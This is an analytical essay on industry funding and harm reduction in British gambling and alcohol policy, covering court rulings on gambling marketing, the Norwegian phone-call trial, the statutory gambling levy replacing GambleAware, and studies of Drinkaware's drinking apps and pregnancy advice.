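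The details are in the Court of Appeal's judgment on the company's appeal, *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). The company built its customer profiles mainly from transactions, one kind of record that Kindred used to detect harm. The company's records show that RTM changed his marketing preferences on 26 July 2017, and it began sending him marketing two days later. In March 2018 it asked customers to consent again under new data protection rules. According to its records, RTM ticked the boxes on 6 April, but he told the court that if he did, it would have been to make the material go away.

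In January 2025 a High Court judge ruled in RTM's favour, which Insurance Journal (2025) reported as a finding of illegal data collection. The judge accepted that RTM had "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". But she held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his consent did not count.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. It held that consent depends on what a customer communicates, such as by ticking a box, and on whether that indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts must judge all of this objectively, so neither RTM's state of mind nor what the company knew about it was relevant to whether he had consented. The court sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly was still open.

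So no ruling against the company over its marketing to RTM stands. The trial judge also made no finding that the company had reason to know about his gambling problem. Separately, the UK's data protection regulator reprimanded the company in September 2024 for unlawfully placing cookies on users' devices, as Slaughter and May's *Sky Betting case update* notes. But the Court of Appeal found no evidence that the company had used cookie data for the direct marketing RTM complained about.

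The case still shows a weakness in relying on consent to protect customers, because the people most drawn to gambling offers may also be the most willing to agree to them.

The company's knowledge could still matter under other parts of the law. Its barrister accepted that a gambling company cannot use its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. The judges also suggested that using a person's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that their ability to choose was compromised.

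### When British operators must intervene

Britain's Gambling Commission requires operators to have and use procedures for contacting customers whose behaviour suggests a problem. Since February 2025 operators have also had to check whether a customer is financially vulnerable once their deposits exceed their withdrawals by more than £150 in any 30 days. The regulator sets this threshold, so an operator cannot raise it to protect revenue. A separate levy now pays for gambling treatment.

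Customers have found it much harder to recover their losses in court. A property tycoon called Gibson sued Betfair for more than £1.4 million he had lost on its betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. The trial judge accepted that he had been a problem gambler since 2015. But Gibson had hidden this from Betfair and given it evidence that he could afford to lose the money. The judge also thought he would probably have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had stopped him.

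The Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal in December 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing on the case, *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties owed* (2025), concludes that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care. They have to intervene only when they know, or ought to know, about a customer's problem gambling.

A duty that depends on what an operator knows gives it a reason not to look too closely, since a sensitive detection system could create obligations that a crude one would not. The words "ought to know" and the regulator's rules reduce this incentive, because an operator cannot simply ignore obvious signs. They don't remove it, because it is hard to prove what a better system would have found.

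### Norway's calls to its biggest losers

The strongest evidence that an operator can help comes from a randomised trial at Norsk Tipping. Jonsson and colleagues selected 3,009 people from the 10,000 customers with the largest losses and put them in groups of three, matched by sex, age and net losses. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to receive a phone call, one a letter and one no contact. Norsk Tipping had no say in the study's design or in what the researchers published.

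The callers were Norsk Tipping staff trained in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. They told customers that they were calling the people who had lost the most money that year. They asked each customer to guess their losses and offered to tell them the real figure. Jonsson writes that customers typically guessed between 20 and 60% of what they had lost. The callers then asked them to think about their habits, and helped them set limits or take a break if they wanted to. The average call lasted six minutes.

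To keep luck out of the results, the researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount a customer would lose on average given the odds of each game. Someone who bets 10,000 kroner on a game that pays back 96% has a theoretical loss of 400 kroner, even if they win. The 12-week results below come from the summary in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, a later study of Dutch gamblers.

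| Group | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| No contact | 3% | 7% |

The effect of the phone call lasted, while the letter's advantage over no contact shrank from 12 percentage points to 6.

The 12-month figures cover only the 596 groups in which both the call and the letter got through. Staff reached 633 of the 1,003 people assigned to a call, and people who answer the phone may be readier to change than people who don't. But the phone group also did better than the no-contact group when the researchers counted everyone assigned to a call, so a difference in readiness cannot explain the whole effect.

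The people who were not contacted also cut back, by 7%. Customers chosen after a year of heavy losses tend to gamble somewhat less the next year even without an intervention. Kindred's report that 87% of flagged customers improved after an intervention therefore calls for caution, because the company gave no figure for similar customers who received none.

The calls were expensive for Norsk Tipping, mainly because of lost revenue. Before the trial, participants' theoretical losses averaged about 5,500 kroner every four weeks. If the calls reduced this by an extra 23 percentage points, the company gave up roughly 16,500 kroner a year per customer reached. More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, so an operator that tracked only retention would hardly have noticed the effect.

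The trial covered only gambling with Norsk Tipping, which had almost 80% of the regulated Norwegian market, so some customers may have moved their spending elsewhere. It also did not measure how severe anyone's gambling problem was, so it shows that people lost less money but not that fewer had a disorder. Few customers gave up gambling, and only about 1% wanted information about a helpline. The calls were a form of harm reduction, which lowers the damage from a habit without requiring people to stop.

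Chatbot companies could run a similar trial. They could show a random group of their heaviest users how much time they had spent on the chatbot, offer to help them set limits, and then measure use and wellbeing.

State ownership probably made the Norwegian calls easier to accept. Jonsson writes that the calls undoubtedly lose the company money, at least in the short term, and that owners who want to copy them must put social responsibility before their own gain. A government bears some of the costs of problem gambling, such as healthcare, so unlike private shareholders, it may save money elsewhere when people gamble less.

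But governments have a financial interest in gambling too. FDJ UNITED, which France privatised in 2019, paid €4.8 billion in gambling levies there in 2025. Private operators can call customers at risk, as FDJ UNITED does, but the trial cannot show whether they would keep making calls that cut revenue this much.

Sweden's state-owned gambling operator, Svenska Spel, began phoning high-risk customers in 2018. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* describes the calls, which go to people who have lost heavily or whose answers to an online self-test suggest a problem. Two or three full-time employees made the calls during the study period.

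## Gambling treatment in Great Britain, from company donations to a compulsory levy

Gambling companies in Great Britain have also paid outside charities to treat people with gambling problems, and for more than twenty years they chose how much to give. Since April 2025 the law has required them to pay a levy instead, and bodies that the industry does not control decide how to spend it. Before the levy, the charities and their regulator tried other ways to make the donations independent of the donors.

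### The failed separation of 2011

The main charity began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but they did not use it, and the trust continued to rely on company donations.

In 2009 one charity, the GREaT Foundation, collected donations from gambling companies, and another, the Responsible Gambling Fund, decided how to spend them. A separate board advised on priorities. InterGame's *RGF terminates agreement with GREaT Foundation* describes the arrangement as an alternative to a levy. It was a form of structural separation, which means giving the profit-making and helping roles different people, budgets, data or organisations.

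The arrangement was fully running by 2010 but collapsed in the summer of 2011, when the Responsible Gambling Fund cancelled its agreement with GREaT. The fund said it was "unable to operate with a degree of independence" (Civil Society, *'Unworkable' funding partnership between gambling charities shut down*, 2011). In PoliticsHome's *How can the Government trust the Responsible Gambling Trust*, an opponent of the bookmakers alleged that GREaT had threatened to stop the money because of the research the fund was commissioning. The writer also said that GREaT's chairman had chaired a bookmakers' association. The alleged threat fits the trustees' own complaint about independence.

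The separation was weak because the fund had only one source of money. It could choose which projects to support, but donors who disliked its choices could withhold the next year's donations.

The industry's fundraisers gained influence from the collapse, at least for a time. InterGame's *GREaT Foundation steps in to save UK helpline* reports that GREaT took over negotiations with GamCare, a treatment charity, about the National Gambling Helpline. Civil Society's *Gambling charities solve dispute by merging* (2011) reports that the fundraising and spending sides agreed in December to merge. In 2012 they became the Responsible Gambling Trust, so a single charity was again both raising the money and spending it.

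### GambleAware's independent board

The merged charity gradually removed industry representatives from its board. By November 2012, half of its trustees were independent and the other half had links to gambling companies. In 2016 it took the name GambleAware and appointed an independent chair, and by 2018 none of its trustees represented the industry.

GambleAware says in a report on its own history that it never acted on operators' requests about how to spend their donations and did not have to account to them for the spending. Every quarter it published the donations it had received, and it had rules on which gifts it would accept and how its staff dealt with donors. In 2024 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, considered a complaint about GambleAware's funding and found no evidence that the industry had influenced the charity's decisions.

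GambleAware's public positions support this defence. The charity argued for tighter rules on gambling advertising and for a compulsory levy, both of which would cost its donors money. It describes its support for a levy as courageous because the levy put its future at risk. But SBC News' *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (2026) notes that GambleAware wanted a levy that left it in charge of the spending.

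None of this ended the dispute, because an independent board can control how a charity spends its money but cannot make donors give again. The Charity Commission's finding answered the charge that GambleAware had favoured the industry, but GambleAware still had a conflict of interest because it had reason to avoid upsetting the companies that funded it.

### The case against voluntary funding

The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required operators to contribute each year but let them choose the amount. *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* (2020), by the Commission's own Advisory Board for Safer Gambling, sets out the problems with this. The target was £10 million a year, or 0.1% of the industry's revenue after paying out winnings. In 2019–20 GambleAware received more than 600 donations. The largest was £552,000, the median was £250, and some companies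 gave £10. Ten companies provided 63% of the money, so losing even one or two of them would have hurt GambleAware's funding.

Companies could also redirect money they had already promised. The five largest operators had pledged £100 million to a body called the Chadlington Committee. In June 2020 their trade association announced that the money would go to GambleAware instead, and some weeks later it said the committee would get £100,000, a thousandth of the original pledge. GambleAware welcomed the four-year pledge because it could finally plan ahead, but the episode showed charities in the field that the industry could withdraw nearly all of a promised donation within weeks.

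GambleAware's income later fell just as sharply, from £86.5 million in 2023–24 to £29.7 million in 2024–25. SBC News attributes the fall to lower donations and a drop in the settlements operators pay when they break the regulator's rules. The levy was about to replace donations, so this was not a typical year. Still, a treatment service is hard to plan when part of its funding depends on how often companies break the rules.

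Researchers who study alcohol and drugs regard direct industry funding as a clear conflict of interest, and the Advisory Board for Safer Gambling thought the same concern might also be keeping health researchers away from gambling. Britain's public research funders had supported about 31 studies of alcohol for every one of gambling. The board said this gap was also because the law treated gambling as a leisure activity, so health departments had not considered it their responsibility.

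Critics also objected to what the charities told the public. *The politics of the Gambling Levy money*, an opinion article in LabourList, argues that bookmakers promoted the idea of "responsible gambling", which directs attention to the gambler's self-control and away from addictive products, to resist reform. It says they spread this idea largely through organisations that took their money.

GambleAware's campaigns give both sides some support. An early campaign, Bet Regret, warned people about the dangers of gambling. GambleAware later concluded from it that campaigns should present harm as a result of heavy marketing and of treating gambling as normal, and in 2023 it launched a campaign against stigma that reflected this view. It still depended on donations then, so its donors evidently did not dictate its message. But the 2023 campaign came more than a decade after the Responsible Gambling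 Trust was founded, and nobody can tell whether a charity with secure funding would have changed its message sooner.

### The NHS stops taking the money

In February 2022 NHS England wrote to GambleAware to end their joint funding and commissioning of specialist gambling clinics. GambleAware says it had long funded and championed the clinics, yet the letter came without prior discussion. It blames the decision on a persistent belief, which it considers false, that the gambling industry influenced its work.

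The NHS could refuse the industry's donations because it had public money. It had one gambling clinic in 2013 and now has 15, according to LabourList. Charities provided most of the treatment, and most of them still relied on the industry after the NHS withdrew because voluntary donations were the only large source of funding in the field.

Aside from the question of bias, GambleAware's leaders and staff spent a great deal of time answering criticism of its funding. This took them away from other work and harmed morale.

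### How the levy works

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 6 April 2025. Under the levy, most operators pay a percentage of the stakes and other gambling income left after they pay out winnings.

| Type of business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online betting, casinos and bingo, and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and bookmakers at racecourses | 0.2% |
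| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, lotteries and suppliers of gaming machines | 0.1% |

The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under a separate law and already contributes to these causes. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling had recommended a flat 1% for everyone. It expected varied rates to cause endless disputes between types of operator, and it saw no clear evidence that some products cause more problem gambling than others. The government varied the rate anyway to keep the burden on each type of business proportionate.

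Suppose a company runs an online casino and a chain of betting shops.

| | Online casino | Betting shops |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes from customers | £2,000 million | £250 million |
| Winnings paid out | £1,900 million | £210 million |
| Revenue subject to the levy | £100 million | £40 million |
| Rate | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Levy | £1.1 million | £200,000 |

This company owes £1.3 million a year under the levy. Under the old voluntary target of 0.1%, it would have given £140,000, though it could have given only £10. The Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025) explains that only revenue from customers in Great Britain counts and that a company cannot reduce its bill by donating to a charity. A company that fails to pay can lose its licence.

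The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, reports that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The Gambling Commission later decided that it should not have charged the levy on revenue from customers abroad and promised refunds, so the final total may be lower. The government has decided to divide the money in fixed proportions.

| Purpose | Share | Amount from £120 million | Who is in charge |
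|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | £24 million | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), with a small part for the Gambling Commission |

Operators can no longer punish a charity by giving it less, but the total the levy raises still depends on how much people gamble. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, reports that online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26. At a rate of 1.1%, the levy on that revenue would rise from about £55 million to £63 million. If prevention greatly reduced people's losses, the treatment budget would shrink, although the need for treatment should shrink too.

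The levy also barely changes operators' incentives. When a customer loses £10,000 at an online casino, the company pays £110 in levy and keeps £9,890 before its other taxes and costs, so it has almost as much reason as before to keep that customer playing. A levy of this size on AI companies would have a similarly small effect on their incentives. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) still described the industry as particularly reliant on a small proportion of higher-spending customers. The committee recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, which would target demand directly.

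The government also has a conflict of interest, because the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) both oversees the levy and is responsible for gambling policy. LabourList accuses the department of caring more about the health of gambling companies than the health of their customers, and says it opposed recent increases in gambling taxes. But the department leaves the distribution of treatment and prevention money to health bodies, which have less reason to protect the industry.

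### The gap in funding in 2026

Companies had to pay their first levy bills by October 2025, but charities could not apply for prevention grants in England until 14 January 2026. They then had just over three weeks to apply. GambleAware closed on 31 March, a week before OHID published its list of successful applicants.

DCMS set up a transition fund to keep existing services from closing. It offered up to three months of money, starting on 1 April, to charities whose bids for levy grants had failed (Civil Society, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026). DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund application guidance* limited the fund to charities that had received money under the voluntary system in the previous two years and required a grant letter or contract as proof. This rule made sense given the fund's purpose, but it excluded charities that had refused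 industry money to avoid a conflict of interest.

OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) lists 33 organisations that would share £25.4 million over two years. The change affected charities unevenly, as a comparison with GambleAware's 2024–25 grants shows.

| Charity | GambleAware grant, 2024–25 | OHID grant, average per year |
|---|---|---|
| YGAM | £3.1 million | £1.5 million |
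| Betknowmore | £1.6 million | £1.5 million |
| Addiction Recovery Agency | £423,000 | £513,000 |
| EPIC Restart Foundation | £454,000 | None |

The comparison is imperfect because OHID pays only for prevention in England, and some of these charities may have other grants for treatment. EPIC Restart Foundation, which supports people recovering from gambling addiction, said it would carry on. Duncan Garvie, whose charity BetBlocker received £1.12 million for its free blocking software, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by SBC News that many important organisations had been unsuccessful and faced "potentially existential challenges".

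LabourList complained that OHID turned away newer, independent charities because of unspecified concerns from its background checks, but "waved through" older ones with healthy reserves built up over years of industry funding. The article doesn't name any rejected charity, and OHID says its process was fair and transparent.

GamCare's finances show how such a bias could arise without favouritism. GamCare received £9.6 million from GambleAware in 2024–25 and won OHID's largest grant, £4.0 million over two years. *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026) reports that its reserves had grown to £16 million as it moved to levy funding. Public bodies have good reason to prefer applicants that are unlikely to go bankrupt. Those applicants were likely to be the charities that had taken the gambling industry's money, because the industry had funded the field for two decades.

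OHID did set conditions to limit the industry's influence. Applicants had to declare their interests and promise to take no direct industry money after 1 April 2026, with an exception for lotteries. They also had to review any materials they had produced with money from the industry or from GambleAware. OHID therefore seems to have treated GambleAware's money as a possible source of bias, even though DCMS had publicly affirmed that GambleAware was independent.

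Later decisions partly answered the critics. In July, UKRI funded a schools and training programme by the charity Gambling with Lives that challenges the industry's "gamble responsibly" message (London South Bank University, *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence*, 2026). On 6 November, OHID added seven organisations to its list, including Gambling with Lives and Gamban, which makes blocking software. That brought the total to 40, according to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026). The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* also lists a grant to Gambling with Lives. Three public funders have therefore supported a charity that criticises the industry's message, which is the best evidence so far that the levy has made the money more independent. But a charity that waited from April to November for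 approval needed other income in the meantime.

### Treatment under the new system

The charities in GambleAware's national network treated 11,960 people between April 2024 and March 2025. Half of those who entered treatment had a first appointment within six days, and 93% of those who completed it reported an improvement. The 93% excludes people who dropped out, and some people would have improved without treatment.

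The House of Lords Liaison Committee cites estimates that between 1.0 and 1.5 million adults have a gambling problem, so the network treated roughly 1% of them that year. Not everyone with a problem wants treatment, but there is still a shortage. *The fragility of gambling recovery care* (Storer, 2026) reports that many residents of Parkland Place, a recovery centre on the coast of North Wales, travel there from across Britain.

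More money should help, though perhaps by less than the size of the levy suggests. GambleAware spent about £35 million on the network in its last full year, or about £2,900 per person treated. At that rate, £60 million would pay for about 20,500 people, at most 2% of those with a problem. The true cost of treatment is lower, because the £35 million also covered the helpline and other support. But even if treatment cost half of the £2,900, the levy would pay for only about one in 25 people with a problem.

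It is too early to say whether the levy has increased the number of people in treatment, because charities only began to receive regular grants from it in April 2026. According to Action Hampshire, NHS England is funding their treatment work through a one-year grant scheme until regional NHS bodies, called Integrated Care Boards, take over in April 2027.

Before the change, charities and other groups worried that three separate funding streams would break up the system GambleAware had joined together. The application rules partly support this concern. NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment VCSE Grant Fund* does not pay for work done before a person is referred to treatment, so charities must ask OHID for that money. A charity that runs awareness sessions and then counsels the people who come forward now needs two grants from two bodies with different deadlines. GambleAware could pay for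 both, and it set common standards for the services in its network. DCMS has set up a board and a working group to coordinate the new funders, but neither provides services or knows the charities as GambleAware's staff did.

Most of the disruption in 2026 came from the timetable, and a levy could be introduced without it. GambleAware had reserves, and the government had a year between the start of the levy and the charity's closure. If OHID and NHS England had chosen their grantees in the autumn of 2025, or if GambleAware had stayed open for another six months, charities could have prepared for a loss of funding or found a replacement. Independence from gambling companies would have been much harder to achieve under the old system, because after sixteen years of new boards, names and rules, donors still decided how much to give.

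## Alcohol companies and the advice charities and apps they fund

British alcohol companies still fund advice about drinking through voluntary donations, as gambling companies funded GambleAware until the levy. One recipient is Drinkaware, a charity whose website, calculators and app help people track how much they drink. Because Drinkaware publishes its advice, researchers can compare it with advice from independent bodies and look for signs of the donors' interests.

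### Drinkaware's donors and management

The Portman Group, the alcohol industry's social responsibility body, launched Drinkaware as a website in 2004. Two years later, after an agreement with the UK's health departments, it made Drinkaware a separate charity. At first, the industry and the public health community had equal seats on the board. After a review in 2013, Drinkaware removed the industry's representatives, and it has also moved out of the building it shared with the Portman Group. It still gets over 90% of its money from the industry, according to *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest*.

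Drinkaware's *Annual Trustees’ Report 2024* (2024) reports 398 supporting organisations, 30% more than the year before. Sim, Chick and colleagues (2020), who were then Drinkaware's medical advisers, wrote that supermarkets gave the most, followed by the hospitality industry and then drinks manufacturers. They thought few people would call a supermarket part of the alcohol industry. Supermarkets depend less on alcohol than brewers do, but they still lose sales when customers drink less.

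Drinkaware's own secondary interest is in next year's donations, since it sells no alcohol. It has hundreds of donors, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, but nearly all of them profit from alcohol. Drinkaware's *Annual Trustees’ Report 2023* estimates that eight million people drink more than the 14 units a week in the official British guidelines. If Drinkaware persuaded them all to cut down to 14, its donors would lose a great deal of business.

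The industry funds similar bodies abroad, including DrinkWise in Australia, Éduc'alcool in Canada and a separate Drinkaware in Ireland. They present themselves as independent, and many people seem to believe them. *Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey suggesting that Australians think the government pays for such groups.

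### A comparison of 25 drinking tools

Roy-Highley, Körner and colleagues (2024), in *Dark patterns, dark nudges, sludge and misinformation*, compared 15 digital tools from industry-funded organisations with 10 that national governments or health services provide or recommend. The tools came from six countries and included drink trackers, quizzes and blood alcohol calculators. The researchers tried them in summer 2022 and checked the health information in each one, its techniques for changing behaviour, and whether it used any of more than 25 misleading strategies and design tricks.

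| Finding | 15 industry-funded tools | 10 independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gave accurate feedback | 5 | 10 |
| Left out cancer | 10 | 1 |
| Left out cardiovascular disease | 12 | 3 |
| Promoted industry-friendly explanations of harm | 7 | 0 |
| Average number of drinks to choose from | 24 | 275 |

Eight of the 15 industry-funded tools contained cues to drink, and six presented drinking as normal. *Industry-funded alcohol-reduction apps contain misinformation, study warns*, a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, quotes the Irish Drinkaware telling users that binge drinking "is widely considered to be the norm". Eight of the tools did not clearly tell users when they were drinking above the guidelines.

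The choice of drinks matters because these tools depend on what users enter, whereas a gambling operator has a record of every bet. Roy-Highley and Petticrew (2025) report in *‘Dark Apps’ uncovered* that 62% of the industry-funded tools offered only small wine glasses. A British unit is 10 ml of pure alcohol, so a small (125 ml) glass of 12% wine contains 1.5 units and a large (250 ml) glass contains 3. Someone who drinks two large glasses on three evenings has had 18 units, which is over the guideline. If they enter six glasses into a calculator that offers only the small size, it will show 9 units and they will think they are well within the guideline.

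The quiz from Ireland's Drinkaware had a similar flaw. Users entered how much they drank last Saturday and a single total for the rest of the week, so the quiz could detect only Saturday binges.

LSHTM called the tools "dark apps", which it defined as apps that intentionally distort a user's sense of risk. But the researchers studied the tools, not the decisions behind them, so they cannot show intent. A small budget could explain a short list of drinks, but it doesn't explain as well why the reported flaws so often made drinking look safer than it is.

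The independent tools were also an unusually good group, because governments and health services had chosen them. U.S. Right to Know's *Alcohol industry-backed apps mislead users, could boost drinking* mentions a 2015 review that found most apps for cutting down on drinking promoted alcohol in some way. That review did not check who had funded the apps. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from official vetting, and an ordinary commercial app with no alcohol industry funding might do little better than Drinkaware's.

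### Pregnancy advice on seven websites

*Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019) criticised what seven industry-funded organisations published about drinking in pregnancy. These organisations were less likely than public health bodies to say that no amount of alcohol is safe. Three of the seven, including Drinkaware, sent rebuttals to the journal.

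Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the same seven websites again in 2022 to see whether the advice had improved. Two researchers who had not worked on the first study coded the pages and checked each other's work. They looked for five useful elements, such as a direct instruction not to drink, and six misleading ones, such as presenting evidence as opinion.

| Website | Useful elements, out of 5 | Misleading elements, out of 6 |
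|---|---|---|
| Drinkaware (UK) | 4, and 1 in part | 2 |
| Éduc'alcool (Canada) | 3 | 5 |
| Aware (South Africa) | 3 | 1, and 1 in part |
| DrinkWise (Australia) | 2 | 1 in part |
| Drinkaware (Ireland) | 2 | 1 in part |

The other two organisations, one American and one international, had no pregnancy advice for consumers. The Irish Drinkaware had three or four sentences, including a statement that no amount is safe. An organisation can have few misleading elements because it publishes very little, so the two columns have to be read together.

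These websites differ widely, although all of them rely on money from the same industry. Industry funding evidently does not lead to a single standard of advice, and Éduc'alcool's managers could have done what others did. The researchers did not code any independent websites this time, so the table cannot show how much the industry's money lowers the standard.

Useful pages were often hard to find. When the researchers searched Drinkaware's UK website for "pregnancy", the first result was its reply to press coverage of the 2019 study, and the advice page came second. But bad software seems to have caused some of these problems. On the American website, a search for FASD, the abbreviation for the disorders that alcohol can cause in an unborn child, highlighted the words "fast" and "faster".

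Drinkaware may have improved in one respect. In 2019 its page on health effects had 45 sections, with pregnancy and related topics in the last four. By 2022, fertility and pregnancy came sixth in a list of nine.

### How accurate statements can mislead

Éduc'alcool's website had a question from a woman who enjoys a glass of wine with a good meal and asks whether she has to change her habits during pregnancy. The answer made these points in this order:

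1. Researchers have not determined "the exact amount of alcohol that is completely safe", and there is no evidence that an occasional drink does harm.
2. The risk of miscarriage, birth defects and other problems rises with how much and how often the mother drinks.
3. The scientific community "believes" that abstaining is the safest choice.
4. "In any case", she can always talk to her doctor.

Only the claim of "no evidence" is too strong, because studies of light drinking in pregnancy have had conflicting results. If Éduc'alcool had written "no conclusive evidence", every statement in its answer would have been defensible, and the answer would still have been reassuring.

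The answer weakens the advice to abstain by putting it near the end, after the reassurance. The wording weakens it further. The phrase "the exact amount" implies that a safe amount exists and that scientists are still measuring it, while "believes" makes a medical recommendation sound like an opinion. The answer also omits the direct "yes" that the woman asked for.

Another answer could state the same facts this way: "Yes. Not drinking is the safest choice. The risk of miscarriage and birth defects rises with the amount you drink, and nobody has found a safe amount. Studies disagree about whether an occasional drink does harm." A fact-checker checking each sentence would find the two versions almost equally accurate.

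Mitchell and colleagues sometimes stretch the word "misinformation", however. Drinkaware's UK page began a paragraph by saying that drinking at any stage of pregnancy can harm the baby, and said twice that not drinking is the safest approach. The researchers counted the paragraph as misleading because the advice came at the end and did not directly tell the reader not to drink. The advice might be better placed earlier, but few readers would conclude that drinking was safe.

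### What Drink Free Days did to Public Health England

In September 2018 Drinkaware and Public Health England (PHE), a government agency, launched Drink Free Days, a campaign encouraging people aged 40 to 64 to go without alcohol on several days a week. PHE told Drinkaware that it could not promise cash but would supply its "One You" health brand and marketing expertise. Drinkaware contributed marketing skills and a good deal of money.

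*The Perils of Partnership* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and Petticrew, 2024) draws on 186 pages of Public Health England's (PHE's) correspondence with Drinkaware and the Portman Group, obtained through freedom of information requests. In August 2018 Duncan Selbie, PHE's chief executive, met a board representing around 50 medical colleges, charities and other organisations. He told Drinkaware afterwards that the board had advised him "in the strongest terms to withdraw PHE support", but that he would not.

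A week before the launch, PHE became worried about how Drinkaware's website described the link between alcohol and cancer. Selbie wrote that the evidence showed alcohol causes cancer, while the website apparently used weaker wording. He asked for medical advisers from both sides to settle the matter by the next day. They then agreed to commission a joint review of the website. Drinkaware wanted to propose the review's terms and to have any recommendations go to its own board, and Selbie agreed.

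This part of the correspondence partly supports the case for partnership, since PHE gained a chance to press for better information on a website with 10 million visitors a year. But by then PHE was also protecting its own reputation and helping Drinkaware answer experts whose advice PHE would normally want. After the launch, a PHE employee suggested that Drinkaware link to PHE's review of the evidence on alcohol, which would help in "closing down the criticisms of these ivory tower professors".

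Selbie said publicly that Drinkaware was not the alcohol industry and that it was wrong to conflate the two. PHE had also been dealing with the industry directly. In October 2017, Selbie had written to the Portman Group that PHE wanted a closer relationship with the alcohol industry, like the one it had with the food industry.

Maani and colleagues argue that the campaign suited the industry because it promoted days off drinking instead of the 14-unit limit, which the Portman Group had opposed. The Portman Group had also asked PHE to keep people with links to certain alcohol charities off its expert panel. The timing fits the researchers' argument, but neither Drinkaware nor the Portman Group asks for this message in the emails quoted. The released documents may be only a small part of what the organisations said to each other.

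PHE expected local directors of public health to promote the campaign, and later paid for an independent study of how they responded. *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest* reports the results. The researchers emailed a survey to 118 directors, received 25 replies, and interviewed 21 directors and local staff.

Of the 25 who replied, 11 had promoted the campaign and 13 had not. Ten thought it was not legitimate for PHE to work with Drinkaware on it, and six thought it was. But only five said Drinkaware's involvement had affected their decision, and nine said it had not. Small budgets, short notice and existing local campaigns also discouraged people from promoting it. One interviewee worried that drinkers would take two alcohol-free days as permission to drink on the other five.

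The opponents interviewed felt strongly, and one director had written to colleagues asking them not to promote the campaign. Others disliked Drinkaware but needed its resources. A director who said they wouldn't touch Drinkaware "with a bargepole" admitted twenty minutes later, "yeah, I probably would". The study had too few replies to show how common each view was across England, but it does show how a shortage of public money can weaken objections to a conflict of interest.

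Drinkaware benefited from the campaign. In its own survey of more than 2,000 adults, 34% said the partnership made Drinkaware more credible. Its website also appeared above the campaign's own site in search results for much of the period, so many people looking for a government campaign landed on Drinkaware's pages. In a 2022 Scottish Government consultation on minimum alcohol prices, the Portman Group cited Drink Free Days as an example of what the industry was already doing about harm.

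### The dispute with Drinkaware's advisers

Sim and colleagues wrote their letter in response to *Dark Nudges and Sludge in Big Alcohol* (2020). In that paper, Petticrew and others accused industry-funded bodies of using "dark nudges", which encourage drinking, and "sludge", which makes health information harder to find or use.

The advisers replied that Drinkaware accepts only unrestricted donations, so donors cannot influence how it spends the money or runs itself. They said they routinely reviewed such criticism, recommended corrections where needed and checked that Drinkaware made them. They had found no evidence of intentional dark nudges or of sludge. They also objected that the paper covered only industry-funded messages, and that one group of academics kept repeating allegations the advisers had found largely incorrect.

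Petticrew, Maani and colleagues (2020) answered that the advisers had defended Drinkaware's reputation without addressing the findings. They argued that researchers can identify misinformation without comparing it with anything. They also cited *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations*, an earlier study which found that industry-funded bodies tweeted less about cancer, advertising and alcohol prices than independent ones did.

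Both sides are partly right about the need for comparisons. A reader can tell whether a page on alcohol is misleading by checking it against the medical evidence. But to blame the funding, researchers need to know whether independent bodies make the same mistakes. The later study of 25 drinking tools provided that comparison, which considerably weakens the advisers' objection.

Their complaint about a single group of academics is still partly fair. Petticrew is an author of all the main studies here except the interviews with local health officials, and in *Alcohol industry conflicts of interest* (2025) he and two colleagues called for bodies like Drinkaware to be disbanded. Much of the work can be checked against public web pages, but no team without a stake in the argument has repeated it yet. The advisers disclosed that they received annual payments from Drinkaware.

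The advisers also quoted publishing guidance that a conflict of interest is "independent of the occurrence of impropriety". They meant that industry funding does not prove wrongdoing, which is true. But by the same reasoning, Drinkaware could still have a conflict even if its advice were accurate and its donations unrestricted.

Drinkaware has since replaced its medical advisory panel with one that includes behavioural scientists, and Sim stepped down in November 2023. The studies of the apps and the pregnancy pages both used material from 2022, so they cannot show whether the new panel has improved anything.

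### The missing evidence on drinking

None of these studies measured whether anyone drank more or less after using an industry-funded tool. Roy-Highley and Petticrew suspect that people falsely reassured by one app will not try a better one. This is plausible, particularly for the wine drinker whose 18 units appear as 9. But a flawed calculator could also help someone who had never counted their drinks.

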